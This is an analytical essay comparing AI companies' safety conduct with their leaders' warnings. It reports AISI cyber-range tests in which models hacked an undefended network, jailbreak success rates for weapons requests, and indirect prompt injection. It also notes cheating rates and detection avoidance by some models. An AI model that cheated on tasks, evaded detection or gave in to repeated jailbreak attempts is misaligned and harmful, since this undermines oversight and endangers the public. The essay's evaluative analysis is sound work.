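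AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models gained access without human help on every run they completed. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
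| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The results overstate what a customer could do with Astra. AISI switched off the safeguards against hacking, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Irregular, a second outside tester, was less alarmed. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but could not break into fully hardened targets. Astra avoided detection in only 52% of the relevant tests, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Detection would matter more at a company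 whose security staff are watching than it did on AISI's undefended network.

OpenAI had already rated both models "Critical" for hacking, its highest danger rating. Under its framework, a model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Irregular's finding makes it debatable whether GPT-6 Astra met this standard, but AISI thought its own results supported the rating. When the evidence is mixed, a company worried about misuse should choose the stricter rating, as OpenAI did.

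The rating does not bar OpenAI from selling the model. By releasing Astra, OpenAI in effect claimed to have the safeguards that its 2025 framework requires before work on a Critical model can continue. If later evidence showed that the safeguards were failing, then by the same reasoning OpenAI would have to strengthen them or withdraw the model. But OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the evidence was good enough, and withdrawing a model that customers rely on is much harder than delaying a release.

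OpenAI did take precautions. It kept the most advanced abilities out of the public version, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests of attempts to get round its hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but the remaining 8.5% is a lot for a model that can break into a secured network for $429.

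Gray Swan's tests of other safeguards allow a comparison with Google. Gray Swan's testers try to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons and measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates look low, but an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the number needed for an even chance of succeeding at least once would be

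ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p),

or about 49 attempts against Astra's chemical safeguards and 12 against Neon's. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who fails with one trick learns from it, and a company can block an account that keeps asking. The company's monitoring therefore matters as much as the model's refusals, and a test of refusals alone can't measure it.

Google does better against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document for an agent to find. Its newest models were among the most resistant. Someone more worried about hijacked agents than chemical weapons might therefore prefer Google's models to OpenAI's.

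AISI has not yet published Zero Energy results for Anthropic, Google or SpaceXSI, but expects to test other companies' models. Until it does, the Astra results can't show that OpenAI is more reckless than its rivals. Before release, OpenAI gave an outside tester a dangerous model with its safeguards removed, which a company trying to hide the danger would not have done. The public learned the results only on 1 December, two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

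### How fast they release, and what they spend

If competition makes companies hurry, their releases should come closer together. The dates below are when each company made its leading models generally available in the second half of 2026, with Anthropic's first release of the series, in June, included for comparison.

| Company | Releases | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, 9 June; Fable 5.1, 1 September; Fable 5.2, 9 November | 84, then 69 |
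| OpenAI | GPT-5.6, 9 July; GPT-6 Astra, 3 September; GPT-6.2 Astra, 17 November | 56, then 75 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, 10 November; Hydrogen, 12 November; Neon, 18 November | 2, then 6 |
| SpaceXSI | Grok 4.5 in July; Grok 4.7 by the start of December | Less than five months for both |

Amodei asked the industry to slow down on 12 September. The next gap between Anthropic's releases was 15 days shorter than the one before, while OpenAI's was 19 days longer, partly because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. This reflects slightly badly on Anthropic, but two gaps are too few to show a trend. A release is also weak evidence of how much a model has improved, and Google's three models were versions of one generation. Anthropic paused general releases at the end of November, so its next gap will be a better test.

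The companies may also be rushing announcements to keep rivals from having the news to themselves. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and OpenAI announced the Critical rating within hours of each other. In November, Google released Neon the day after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The timing could be a coincidence, since the companies release models so often.

The government can also lengthen the gaps. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the American government's request. Officials had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. Both companies waited, but because the government had asked them to, the delays are not evidence of what their leaders believe.

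Capital spending is an even poorer measure of how hard each company is racing. Alphabet builds data centres for its search engine, YouTube and cloud customers as well as for Gemini, and SpaceXSI also builds rockets. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a good deal of the construction done for them appears in other companies' accounts. Anthropic does, however, now have far more money to spend. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that it raised more than $81 billion when it sold shares on 19 November.

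Lobbying totals have the same problem, because Google also lobbies about advertising and antitrust, among other things. Political donations are more revealing, though the largest came from individuals. Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 American elections, mostly to elect Trump. His spending may have had little to do with AI, but Trump then opposed most regulation of AI, which left the government less willing to pass the rules Musk had been asking for since 2017. Brockman helped to fund Leading the Future, which supports candidates who want light rules. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules, and this is the only one of the three donations that clearly fits a fear of AI catastrophe.

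### The four companies side by side

The table combines the new measurements with the main actions from earlier years.

| Company | Causes its leaders name | Conduct that fits | Conduct that does not | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Misalignment, misuse and seizure of power, all made worse by a race | Low cheating rate; strongest models limited to selected users; support for binding rules | Dropped its promise to pause alone; released faster after calling for a slowdown | Whether it would delay for longer than rivals could catch up; Zero Energy results |
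| OpenAI | Loss of control, concentration of power, misuse | Lowest cheating rate; held back GPT-6.1 Astra; let AISI test without safeguards | Sells models it rates Critical; opposed government approval in 2025 | An outsider's judgement of whether Astra's safeguards are enough |
| Google | Misuse and loss of control | Newer models cheat less; strong defence against hijacked agents | Three releases in nine days; weaker safeguards than OpenAI's against chemical and biological misuse | Any release delayed for safety by the people now in charge |
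| SpaceXSI | Dishonest AI, and AGI as a greater risk than nuclear weapons | Musk's support for SB 1047 and for a slowdown | Grok 4.7 cheated in half its runs; an F for safety | Any costly step taken for safety |

Google's row is the hardest to interpret. Hassabis named the causes, but Kavukcuoglu and Pichai decide what Google releases. A mismatch between his warnings and Google's conduct may show only that he was overruled or no longer takes part in those decisions. A mismatch at SpaceXSI can't be explained this way, because Musk both gives the warnings and runs the company.

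OpenAI has at least one precaution that addresses misalignment directly. It reports that it monitors the full record of what its models think and do, and that a new model has to pass an alignment evaluation before employees can use it. This protects against harm inside the company, which limits on release can't do. But the evidence is OpenAI's own description, and to confirm it, outsiders would need the kind of access Amodei proposed for embedded evaluators.

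### Why costly acts are better evidence

Leaders who believe that AI might kill everybody have a reason to say so, but leaders who don't believe it may also say so because it attracts attention or pleases worried employees. Since the statement is easy for either to make, it is weak evidence of what a leader believes.

A costly act can distinguish a leader who believes AI could cause a catastrophe from one who doesn't, because only the believer expects to get something important for the money. If a six-month delay costs $5 billion and makes a catastrophe less likely, the believer may think it worth the money, while someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would see only a $5 billion loss. The economist Michael Spence made this kind of reasoning famous in 1973 with an example about education. A degree can show employers that a worker is able, even if the worker learned nothing useful, as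 long as getting it is harder for less able people.

Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. An observer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a leader believes the warnings, and then sees one of the following.

| What the observer sees | Chance of this if the leader believes | Chance if the leader doesn't | New probability that the leader believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public warning | 90% | 80% | 53% |
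| A costly delay | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| No delay | 60% | 95% | 39% |
| A delay that also helps the business | 40% | 30% | 57% |

The last column is the believer's chance divided by the sum of the two chances. For the costly delay, this gives 40 / (40 + 5), or 89%. The warning barely changes the observer's estimate. The absence of a delay lowers the probability only to 39%, because many believers also keep going when they think that stopping on their own would achieve nothing.

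A company can benefit from a delay even if it loses sales. The delay may help it recruit researchers who care about safety, reassure banks and governments that are choosing a supplier, or avoid a lawsuit over a dangerous model. The company can also use the time to improve the product. Anthropic received favourable publicity for delaying its next training run and for its earlier restriction of Mythos, though both may also have cost it money.

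Amodei says Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. To tell these cases apart, one would want to know what the company expected to lose when it made the decision, rather than what happened to its share price afterwards.

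The most persuasive sacrifices are therefore large ones that nobody hears about at the time. OpenAI's autumn pauses in training partly meet that standard, since Altman said that few people noticed them. But the pauses were short, and he later told a magazine about them.

### Whether stopping alone would be useless

Amodei said in 2025 that safety efforts fail unless a company's leaders have sincere motives. Outsiders can't observe motives, but they can consider what they would expect to see under each explanation for the mismatches between what leaders say and what their companies do.

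The leaders say they mean their warnings, but that somebody will build powerful AI whatever one company does, as Altman argued to Musk in 2015. This explains why someone who fears AI would run an AI company, and why companies racing to build it might sincerely ask for rules that bind everybody.

Mowshowitz's objection to the race to the top, that taking part speeds up the race, applies here too. The explanation also justifies less than its supporters claim, because it can justify staying in the race but not being careless while in it. OpenAI has one of the most capable models in the world and the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan measured, so a company evidently can keep up with its rivals and still keep its agents from cheating. Musk's need to compete therefore doesn't explain Grok 4.7's rate of 50.9%.

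If a leader refused a limit that every major rival had accepted and that inspectors could check, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. Altman's opposition in 2025 to requiring government approval is weaker evidence, because the requirement would have bound only American companies and he could argue that China would carry on. He could not make that argument if Congress and the Chinese government both offered such a limit.

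### Whether the warnings are advertising

Many critics think that talk of extinction is a way to sell AI, because it makes the product seem extremely powerful and the company seem more trustworthy than one that doesn't worry in public. In September, weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans. Axios reported that people widely saw his post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing".

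The timing was at least convenient for Anthropic. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September, and the company filed to go public on 26 October. It sold shares on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Hiscott and Hendrycks describe as the largest initial share sale ever. It announced the delay to its training run 11 days later. Critics can say that Amodei's warnings kept the company in the news while investors were deciding whether to buy, and that it accepted a costly delay only after it had their money.

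But the sale can't explain why the warnings began. Amodei gave his 10% to 25% estimate in 2023, and Legg described the danger in 2011, when DeepMind had nothing to sell. The latest warnings were also bad advertising to prospective shareholders. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety published the MisAnthropic Statement, which drew attention to the risks Anthropic was taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, including Nobel laureates. Hiscott and Hendrycks also report new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, and a lawyer in such a case could quote an executive's warnings against the company.

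Marketing probably affects the wording and timing of warnings more than whether the speaker believes them. A company that only wanted to advertise would describe a vague, distant power and avoid mentioning specific faults in products already on sale. Publishing embarrassing test results about a current model is therefore evidence against the marketing explanation, especially if customers leave as a result. Evidence for it would be warnings that faded now that the shares are sold, but Amodei's second essay, published 11 days after the sale, suggests that they haven't faded.

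### Whether the companies want rules that protect them

Regulatory capture means that companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them and use those rules to keep competitors out. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it was using fear to get regulation that would damage start-ups. He made the same charge against Amodei's outline for a law in November 2026. A spokesperson for Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, had already told *Fortune* in August 2025 that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic, as Lichtenberg reports.

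The worry is reasonable, because safety rules often have fixed costs. If audits and evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue would spend half. A rule that requires monitoring might also, in effect, ban open models, because their developers can't monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

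Amodei said it was an "outrageous lie" that he wants to control the industry because he thinks only he can build AI safely. Anthropic added that the transparency standard he supported would apply to Anthropic too. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, and Amodei's outline for a law both put their strictest duties on the largest or most advanced developers, so a start-up would avoid most of the cost in the example above. His accusers have interests too. Amodei wants tighter limits on chip sales to China, and those limits cost Nvidia money.

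He was less convincing about open models. He called the subject a "red herring" because nobody can read a language model's workings the way programmers read open-source code. That is true, but Nvidia's complaint was about who may distribute models, and a rule can drive out open developers whether or not anyone understands how their models work.

The size thresholds answer the charge about start-ups better than the charge about rivals nearly as large as Anthropic. A limit on the rate of progress would help Anthropic keep its lead over those rivals, even if smaller companies were exempt. A company's support for a rule that costs it more than it costs its competitors would be evidence against capture. Amodei's refusal to accept protection from lawsuits is a small example, since the company with the most widely used dangerous model would have the most to lose. Altman's record also counts against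 the theory. A market leader trying to capture its regulator should have kept asking for the licences he requested in 2023, but by 2025 he was calling government approval disastrous. He may have concluded that under Trump he could avoid regulation entirely, which would cost his company even less than licensing.

### Whether the message depends on the listener

A less dramatic explanation is that leaders emphasise whatever suits their audience. They talk to legislators about biological weapons, to bankers about financial stability and to investors about growth. Former OpenAI employees made a harsher version of this charge in 2024, when they accused Altman of opposing the regulation he had called for. OpenAI had also asked European officials for lighter treatment not long before Altman asked American senators for a licensing agency.

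Some of the variation in what company leaders emphasize to different audiences is ordinary courtesy. Amodei told senators in 2023 that he was starting with biology because it was the risk they could do most about, and a speaker who gave every audience the same lecture would be less useful to all of them. The variation becomes misleading when it would lead two audiences to opposite conclusions about what the company wants, as it could have done with officials in Brussels and Washington.

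The explanation also fails to account for some of the largest changes. Altman spoke to the Senate both before and after he reversed his position on licensing, so his audience was much the same, though the politics had changed. In 2026 he told a reporter on Capitol Hill that the chance of extinction was "very low", and six weeks later he told *Fortune*, a magazine that investors read, that he would defy his investors to stop a dangerous project. Someone simply telling people what they wanted to hear would have reassured the investors and alarmed the politicians he wanted rules from.

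The best evidence against this explanation would be a leader giving the same account of the danger to different audiences within a few weeks, including those who would rather not hear it. This is easier to check at companies that sell shares to the public, because American law requires them to tell investors about serious risks to the business, and they can be sued for misleading investors. From now on, anyone can compare what Amodei tells Anthropic's shareholders about losing control of AI with what he tells Congress and what his head of alignment writes on X.
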